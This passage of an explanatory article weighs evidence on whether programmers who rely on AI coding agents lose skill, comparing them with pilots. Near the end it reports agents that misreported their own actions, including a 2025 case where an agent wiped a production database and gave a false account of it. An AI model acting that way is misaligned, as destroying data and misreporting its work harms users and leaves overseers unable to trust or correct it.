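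The two results also use different measures, which makes them harder to compare. The rating result depends on how strong a user's AI-style pattern was after ChatGPT's release, and the ICPC result depends on how much the pattern had changed. When Yao looked at change among Codeforces users in general, those who had moved towards the pattern didn't gain significantly less than others. If letting AI do the work slows learning, they might be expected to gain less, unless enough of them used it well to cancel out the harm.

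The qualifying rounds may also have changed how people practised. A student who expects a contest without AI has a reason to work through problems themselves, as do chess players who train with a computer. Yao couldn't tell whether the rounds had this effect or only selected people who would have practised that way anyway. The difference matters to an employer deciding whether to test programmers without AI, because a test that only selects skilled people wouldn't improve anyone's skills.

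### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Programming records can also show what happens when developers suddenly lose a tool. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban began and four after.

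The Italians' output and its quality barely changed overall, except that they closed fewer issues (the bug reports and tasks on a project's list). Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, up from roughly 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. These improvements peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Cruces and colleagues cite the study as finding the opposite, that the gap widened in favour of experienced users, but the 2024 paper doesn't support that reading.

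Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down. They cite a test from that period in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. An experienced programmer would have been more likely to spot a bad answer. ChatGPT may also have just been a distraction, although that wouldn't explain why only beginners improved.

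Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the whole ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it began. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, and that less experienced developers had benefited most from having it. They argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. Beginners could have been briefly more active even if output fell over the month, but the two studies also used different comparison countries and output measures.

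Bonabi and colleagues also report that the ban reduced "skill acquisition" by 8.4%. They measured this by whether developers began using new programming languages, which is a poor measure of unaided performance. A developer can publish a program in a new language while ChatGPT supplies most of the knowledge, much as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

Neither study could have detected much skill decay. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so hardly anyone had relied on it long enough to forget how to program. Many developers also still had help, because Copilot and rival chatbots remained available and people could get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The first few days show that most developers could carry on without an early chatbot. The 6.4% fall over the month is best read as the effect of losing a useful tool rather than a loss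 of skill.

A ban on today's tools would take away far more. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents said they used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in the previous year's survey. Respondents can differ between surveys, and those in Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part, so they are not a random sample (Our World in Data, 2026). Even so, a developer who hands whole tasks to an agent would have to take over much more work than one who was asking a chatbot questions in 2023.

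### What developers say has changed

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% said more. On average, they reported spending about as much time on debugging as before and very slightly more on reviewing code.

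If lack of practice erodes skill, these answers suggest that skill at writing code would decline before skill at debugging. But the second survey was in April 2025, when far fewer developers used agents every day, and agents now do much of the debugging as well. Vella and Blincoe also found that developers' time had shifted significantly from creating code towards checking it, and that they spent much of their effort directing the AI and correcting its mistakes. One engineer wrote that they had been more cautious six months earlier, "with a lot more fact checking". Another said that AI "destroys process of learning something new" because it gives a working solution without an understanding of why it works.

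Developers in a smaller survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), reported that AI had changed the activities around coding more than the coding itself. They did less decomposition (breaking a problem into smaller parts), but reported only small differences in how much they wrote, reorganised and fixed code. This seems to conflict with Vella and Blincoe's result, but the questions differed, and a developer can produce as much code as before in much less time. Nobody knows yet whether developers' skill at decomposition will decline, since directing an agent may require a good deal of it.

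Few if any surveys in 2026 seem to have asked developers directly whether they could still do their jobs without AI. Vella and Blincoe asked about skill development and people's confidence in their abilities, but their paper doesn't report the answers. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which compares developers' answers with logs of their work, found that 61.3% relied on AI tools more than when they first adopted them and 14.5% relied less. Growing reliance makes skill decay more plausible, but a person can rely heavily on a tool and still be able to work without it.

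The closest survey question about developers' own skill loss is in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), where 64.2% of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge and 73.7% named over-dependence on AI. Respondents could have noticed these problems in themselves, seen them in colleagues or read about them. One described a decline in hands-on problem-solving as team members came to rely on AI. According to the paper, the answers don't establish any measurable change in ability.

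Some of the interviews are more informative because they describe particular experiences. A developer in the same study had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could check that the program worked but couldn't check the code. That is a clear case of failed acquisition, and it would matter as soon as something broke. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued having written code themselves partly because people who know the code well feel they can fix faults in live systems faster. Such a developer has the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge thought operators needed to take over from automation. An engineer who reviewed an agent's work in a hurry might lack it.

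Another developer in those interviews recalled working before Copilot, when "you need to know how to analyze". Junior developers no longer get that experience. But a colleague used the assistant to look up security topics they hadn't known about, so it could also teach people things they would otherwise have missed.

### Skill loss on developer forums

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and identified 15 themes. One was "skill-atrophy", a decline in developers' ability because they rely on AI. One poster complained that many people in the field let AI do their jobs and "slowly let their brains rot away".

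This post accuses other programmers rather than reporting the writer's own decline. A Hacker News commenter argued that using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but nobody becomes one if AI does all their early work. The second post is about failing to learn a skill rather than losing one, although Baltes and colleagues file both under the same theme.

The posts can't show how common either view is, because the researchers found them by searching for "ai slop", a term for low-quality AI output that people who are happy with their tools seldom use. They also excluded one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The study is a good record of what critics worry about, but Baltes and colleagues don't present it as a measure of anyone's skill.

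### Why developers could be wrong about their own skills

Like the Finnish accountants, developers can lose skill without noticing if they always use their tool. When an agent fixes every bug, the program works and the programmer has approved the fix, so nothing seems wrong. In both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 84% of engineers said AI had made them more productive, which could be true even if they had become worse at working without it.

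Pilots' ratings of their own flying were unrelated to how well they flew, so there is little reason to trust programmers' ratings of their own skills without a test. Programmers may also hesitate to admit to an employer, or even in an anonymous survey, that they can no longer do part of their job. The choice of respondents can also hide skill loss. Vella and Blincoe included only engineers who were using AI, so anyone who had stopped because their skills were slipping would not appear in the results.

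People may predict trouble better than they notice it while they have help. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, describes an unfinished experiment in which programming students with ChatGPT felt more confident and found the tasks simpler, but were less confident that they could apply the skills later without it. If that result holds up, asking developers how they feel while using AI will produce more positive answers than asking how they would manage without it.

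Developers can exaggerate a loss as well. Someone whose coding agent goes down for an afternoon may mistake the lack of help for a loss of skill. They may also have forgotten names and syntax that they can look up in seconds, but still be able to design a program as well as before. People who remember debugging easily by hand may have forgotten the days they spent stuck, so their memories aren't a reliable baseline. A survey that lists "skill degradation" among the challenges may lead people to choose it when they wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

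Developers also disagree about what counts as a loss. In a forum discussion in March, pixxelkick (2026) argued that skills fade only if programmers play video games while their agents work, and that those who spend the time on harder problems improve faster than before. Another user replied that this was still skill atrophy, "just in skills you don't value". Both could be right about the same programmer, who might be getting better at design while losing the ability to write routine code. If asked in a survey whether AI had damaged their skills, that programmer would answer according to whether they still valued being good at routine coding.

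## Where programmers resemble pilots and where they differ

Pilots who fly with automation mostly keep their hand-eye skills but seem to have more trouble navigating and diagnosing faults without it. Whether programmers can expect something similar depends on six features of the two jobs.

| Feature | Airline pilots | Programmers who use agents | Effect in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of skill | Hand-eye and cognitive | Almost all cognitive | Loss probably larger |
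| Mastery before automation | Usual | Usual for seniors, not for juniors | Decay smaller for seniors, failed acquisition more likely for juniors |
| Time at takeover | Seconds or minutes | Often hours, sometimes minutes | Cost usually smaller |
| Visibility of errors | Alarms for many failures | Wrong code can pass its tests | Cost larger |
| Checking by the person | Watching instruments | Reading and testing code | Loss smaller if the checking is thorough |
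| Tests of unaided skill | Every year | None required | Loss harder to notice |

### Cognitive skill and earlier mastery

Pilots' hand-eye skills held up best in the simulator test by Casner and colleagues, but programming requires almost no hand-eye skill. Those pilots had trouble diagnosing faults, a task that resembles debugging, and AI agents now do much of the debugging. Design skills will probably fade less, because a programmer who directs agents still has to decide what to build.

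Most senior programmers learned to code by hand, as most captains learned to fly on basic instruments, so their skills should fade slowly and return quickly. Junior programmers lack this protection. Unlike pilots, they don't need a licence, so a company can employ someone who has never traced a fault alone. A researcher quoted in Scientific American expects that the next generations of programmers "may not understand the foundations of coding that well at all". Never learning the skills is therefore likely to be a bigger problem in programming than in aviation.

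Experience supervising coding agents doesn't seem to make up for weak programming skills. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people check a coding agent's Python code, some of which contained hidden defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. The exact rates are uncertain because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

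### How much time a programmer has

A programmer who loses an agent during ordinary work can look things up, ask a colleague or wait. Losing an hour is annoying but rarely matters much. On 29 September 2026, for example, a fault affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the connection other companies' software uses to reach Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) gives the start as 14:00 UTC and the recovery of most services as 14:59.

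Switching to another company's agent may not help during an outage. Lyon (2026) reports in *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* that users complained of trouble with Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all on 3 September.

Minutes matter when a service that customers depend on breaks while the agent is unavailable. That should be rare if the two failures are unrelated. Suppose a service is down for two hours a month, and the agent for one hour of the month's 730:

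expected overlap = 2 hours × (1 ÷ 730) ≈ 10 seconds a month

The overlap would be much longer if one fault, such as a failure at a shared cloud provider, stopped both.

Programmers will probably have to take over more often because the agent can't solve a problem than because it has stopped working. InfoQ (2026) calls this the "Leftover Principle": automation handles the routine failures and leaves the unusual ones to people who now get less practice. PagerDuty, which sells software for responding to outages, expects engineers to lose the easy incidents that teach them how to resolve hard ones. Google's *AI in SRE* describes autonomous agents that the company is developing for complex on-call work, so engineers may soon have no easy incidents left. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to software, and so far it is based on engineers' expectations, not measurements.

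### Errors that look like success

Cockpits have alarms for many failures, although the Asiana crew got no clear warning that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed. A crash or a failed test gives a programmer a similar warning, but code can be wrong without crashing or failing a test.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six short tasks to do with a coding agent, and planted errors in the agent's code for four of them. An automatic check caught the errors in two of those tasks and missed them in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants readily dealt with the errors the check caught, but fixed only 28 of the 71 it missed (39%). In 79% of the tasks where participants also missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

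A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but only six people contributed those 11 tasks.

The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment can't show how often real agents make them. It does show that programmers may not realise they need to take over. This makes lost skill more harmful, since programmers have to spot the problem before they have any reason to look for it.

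### Checking and required tests

A programmer who reads an agent's code carefully gets some practice, probably more than a pilot gets from watching a display. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Those who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

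Many people check much less than this. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom checked only whether the finished program worked. One said their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

Better tools may reduce checking further, even in a well-run company. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is working, so the organisation spends less on keeping people in practice. The model compares a less informative checker with a more informative one:

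| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while it works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The percentages depend on assumptions and aren't measurements. The model is useful because the managers in it foresee the loss of skill and accept it to save money, whereas the managers of the Finnish accountants didn't know it was happening.

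Pilots have to pass a simulator check every year, but programmers can work for decades without an unaided test. Aviation's checks do leave gaps. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Still, an airline has some chance of discovering that a pilot can't cope without automation, while a software company may discover that a programmer can't cope without AI tools only during an outage.

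### Does AI erode skill more than earlier automation did?

*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI could harm skills more than the automation pilots use. The argument starts from the finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones without practice. Ordinary automation follows rules its developers wrote, and an autopilot usually disengages when conditions leave its normal range. An AI assistant does more of an expert's thinking, such as recognising patterns, predicting outcomes and recommending what to do, so people who use one regularly get less practice at the skills most likely to fade.

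They also expect experts not to notice their skills declining. A surgeon who operates every week with an AI assistant sees the operations succeed and may assume their own skills are as good as ever, whereas a surgeon who hasn't operated for a year knows they are out of practice. Learners can make the same mistake by taking good results with the tool as proof that they understand the task.

Macnamara and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between AI and earlier automation. The flight management computer follows fixed rules, but it took over navigation, a cognitive skill, and Casner's pilots struggled to navigate without it. The Finnish accountants' software was rule-based too. The amount of thinking a tool takes over probably matters more than whether it is AI. A coding agent can take over nearly all the thinking in a task, so the contrast may still hold for programmers.

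In 2024, some researchers knew of no studies on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Researchers have since tested the effect on learners many times, with mixed results. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Experiments on programmers suggest that the result depends on whether people ask for explanations or finished code.

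Robotic surgery, one of the two fields Macnamara and colleagues use as examples, also provides contrary evidence. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching with AI that showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. At the final assessment, without this guidance, they outperformed the control group on six measures. But stitching is largely a hand-eye skill, so the result only partly answers an argument about cognitive skills.

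There is much less evidence that experts lose skill. The 2026 clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish colonoscopy result "an early signal", and the senior patent lawyers improved. Nobody seems to have tested experienced programmers in this way. It also appears that nobody has given one group an AI assistant and another a rule-based tool for the same job, which would show whether AI is worse for skill.

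The evidence on awareness is indirect. Dissanayake's participants were too confident in particular solutions, which isn't the same as overrating their own skill. Wu and colleagues found that people solved logic puzzles faster with AI than they later did alone, so anyone who judged their ability by the assisted results would have overestimated it. To test awareness directly, researchers could have programmers predict their unaided scores and then measure those scores.

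### Will programmers still need the skill?

Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may not need to keep a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task. Programmers have given up skills before. Most no longer write assembly language, a notation close to the processor's own instructions, because compilers produce those instructions for them. The speaker in a talk published by InfoQ asks, "Who writes assembly anymore?" but still wants junior engineers to learn how to monitor automation. Similarly, *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) points out that nobody makes students build their own fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies.

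Calculators are an encouraging precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

The main objection is that earlier tools such as compilers left the person to work out the solution. A compiler translates a program whose logic somebody has already designed, while an agent turns a loose request into a design and makes many choices along the way. Commenters on Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* argued about this. One called agents the next rung on a "ladder of abstraction", and another replied that using them means "outsourcing all of your thinking". That reply goes too far, because directing an agent well takes thought. But programmers can't yet safely trust an agent's output without reading it, as they usually can with a compiler's.

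Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Tasks they could complete with an 80% success rate were about a quarter as long. Agents have advanced a long way since then, but a company running a payment system needs a success rate far above 80%.

Some failures of AI coding tools are hard to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on real coding sessions in which agents misunderstood what developers wanted or misreported their own actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which an agent wiped a production database and gave a false account of it. PagerDuty predicts that AI code review will be better than human review on average but worse in the rare cases that wake engineers at night.

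A rough formula shows what would have to happen for the skill to stop mattering:

failures that skill resolves = failures agents can't fix × (share skilled people fix − share others fix)

Suppose, as an invented example, that coding agents leave 20 failures a year for programmers to fix. If programmers who are in practice fix 60% of them and those who are out of practice fix 40%, the first group fixes four more a year. If better agents leave only five failures a year, but these are so hard that the rates fall to 30% and 20%, the difference is one failure every two years. That might still justify the cost of keeping programmers in practice at a bank or hospital, but probably not at a company whose website can be down for an afternoon. A second agent from another supplier might be a cheaper backup.

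Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people can stop overseeing agents because AI will become well aligned, meaning it will reliably do what people intend. They argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this depends on, and that regulations already require human oversight of some systems. These are good reasons to preserve the ability to judge code for now, but not to preserve every programming skill.

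Forgetting syntax does little harm, since a programmer can look it up. Diagnosing faults and judging whether code does what people need are harder skills to give up as long as someone is responsible for the result. Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University made a similar distinction in Communications of the ACM, where he suggested "non-negotiable" skills such as verifying a calculation.

Newport worries about deskilling in the economists' sense. He thinks that managing agents takes less skill than writing good code, and that companies will respond by offering fewer jobs and paying less for them. Programmers might therefore want to keep their skills to protect their bargaining power, even if their employers no longer need those skills.

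### A failed service and a lost navigation computer

Suppose an online shop's payment service starts rejecting orders while the team's coding agent is down, and the programmer on call has left nearly all debugging to agents for two years. Now suppose a pilot approaching an airport loses the flight management computer and has to navigate by radio beacons.

The pilot's aircraft still flies normally, but at 180 knots it covers three nautical miles every minute. The pilot has to work out where the aircraft is, which point comes next and what altitude to hold there. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's test made navigational errors when they tried this. On a real flight, the other pilot can check the chart, and a controller with radar can give headings to fly. The crew can also ask to circle while they work out the problem, as long as they have enough fuel.

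The payment service is losing money, but the programmer doesn't have to keep an aircraft from hitting a mountain, as a pilot might. The programmer can often restore the service without knowing what went wrong, by undoing the most recent change. If that works, the diagnosis can wait until the agent is available again. Undoing the change still takes judgement, because if it also altered how the database stores orders, going back to the old code could damage them.

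If undoing the change doesn't help, the programmer has to find the fault by reading the logs, forming a theory and testing it. Like the Honeywell pilots who couldn't find the right page, the programmer may know what information they need but have forgotten how to get it. Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers who seldom troubleshoot by hand get worse at structured debugging. They also know less about the system's recent behaviour. An engineer who left last week's work on the payment service to an agent would miss an odd reading that someone who had done the work might spot at once.

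The usual next step is to find whoever wrote the broken code. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache notes that the records will still name an author, but that person may have prompted an AI to write the code and not know it either. Pilots are better off in this respect because approach charts are written for people to follow.

Code written with AI may be no harder to work with than code written without it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-part experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first part, some added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, different developers each extended a randomly assigned result without AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original developer had used AI. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before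 coding agents were common, and extending a working program is easier than repairing a broken one under pressure.

A senior programmer in this situation would probably be slow but know how to proceed, and might regain some speed within the hour. A junior who has never debugged without an agent may not know where to start. A pilot in the same position would be in much more danger, but would probably have had to learn to navigate to get through licensing and airline training.

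### Practice, active checking and tests

Aviation's remedies would be fairly easy to copy in programming, but no published trial appears to have tested them on professional programmers over months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The nuclear industry has a stricter model. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators keep their licences active only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must do 40 hours under supervision before they return.

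Programmers could practise more cheaply than pilots or reactor operators, because a team can recreate an old failure in a copy of its system without risk to customers. Practice time would be better spent on debugging than on writing routine code, since programmers need to debug when they take over from the AI. Feedback also seems important, since regular days without AI may not have been enough to maintain the Polish doctors' skills.

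To check actively, people could commit to their own view before they see the AI's. *Borrowed or kept* tested this with a writing task and reported that people who had followed instructions to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse without it 20 minutes later than people who had never used AI. People who had to set out their own position first did not reason worse. A programmer could do the same by writing down the likely cause of a bug before asking an agent. The experiment covered one short session, so it supports trying this habit but can't show that the habit would preserve skill for years.

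*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026), from Accenture, makes a more elaborate proposal, a prototype called SHIELD that works alongside a coding agent. SHIELD records what the agent changed and why, and estimates whether the developer understands the idea behind the change. If not, it queues a question for the developer to answer when convenient. A developer who answers poorly gets a short lesson and another question later. In the paper's example, an agent changes how a payment system retries failed messages, and SHIELD asks the developer to explain the main idea. The team has shown the prototype to colleagues but has not yet run user studies. SHIELD teaches concepts but doesn't make developers debug, so it may help juniors who never learned something more than seniors who are out of practice.

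Companies could also plant known errors in an agent's code and see whether reviewers catch them, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a way to spot declining judgement. *A Tool-Invariant Framework* proposes similar weekly exercises for students and calls the design "a bet". Dissanayake's results suggest that companies would have to plant errors frequently, because people became less careful again after a single correct task. Companies would also need to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed before the code reached customers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Airlines have the same difficulty with flight data monitoring.

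A company could test programmers once or twice a year by giving them an unfamiliar fault in a realistic system, with ordinary documentation but no AI agent.

A company would also need to set its pass mark above the minimum it needs in an outage, because retraining takes time. In an example from Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes effect in the fourth. The team has to get through three rounds of loss first:

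starting skill = minimum ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 × minimum

The team therefore needs to start with about 37% more skill than the minimum. Nobody has measured the corresponding rate of loss for debugging, so a software company would have to estimate it from its own tests.
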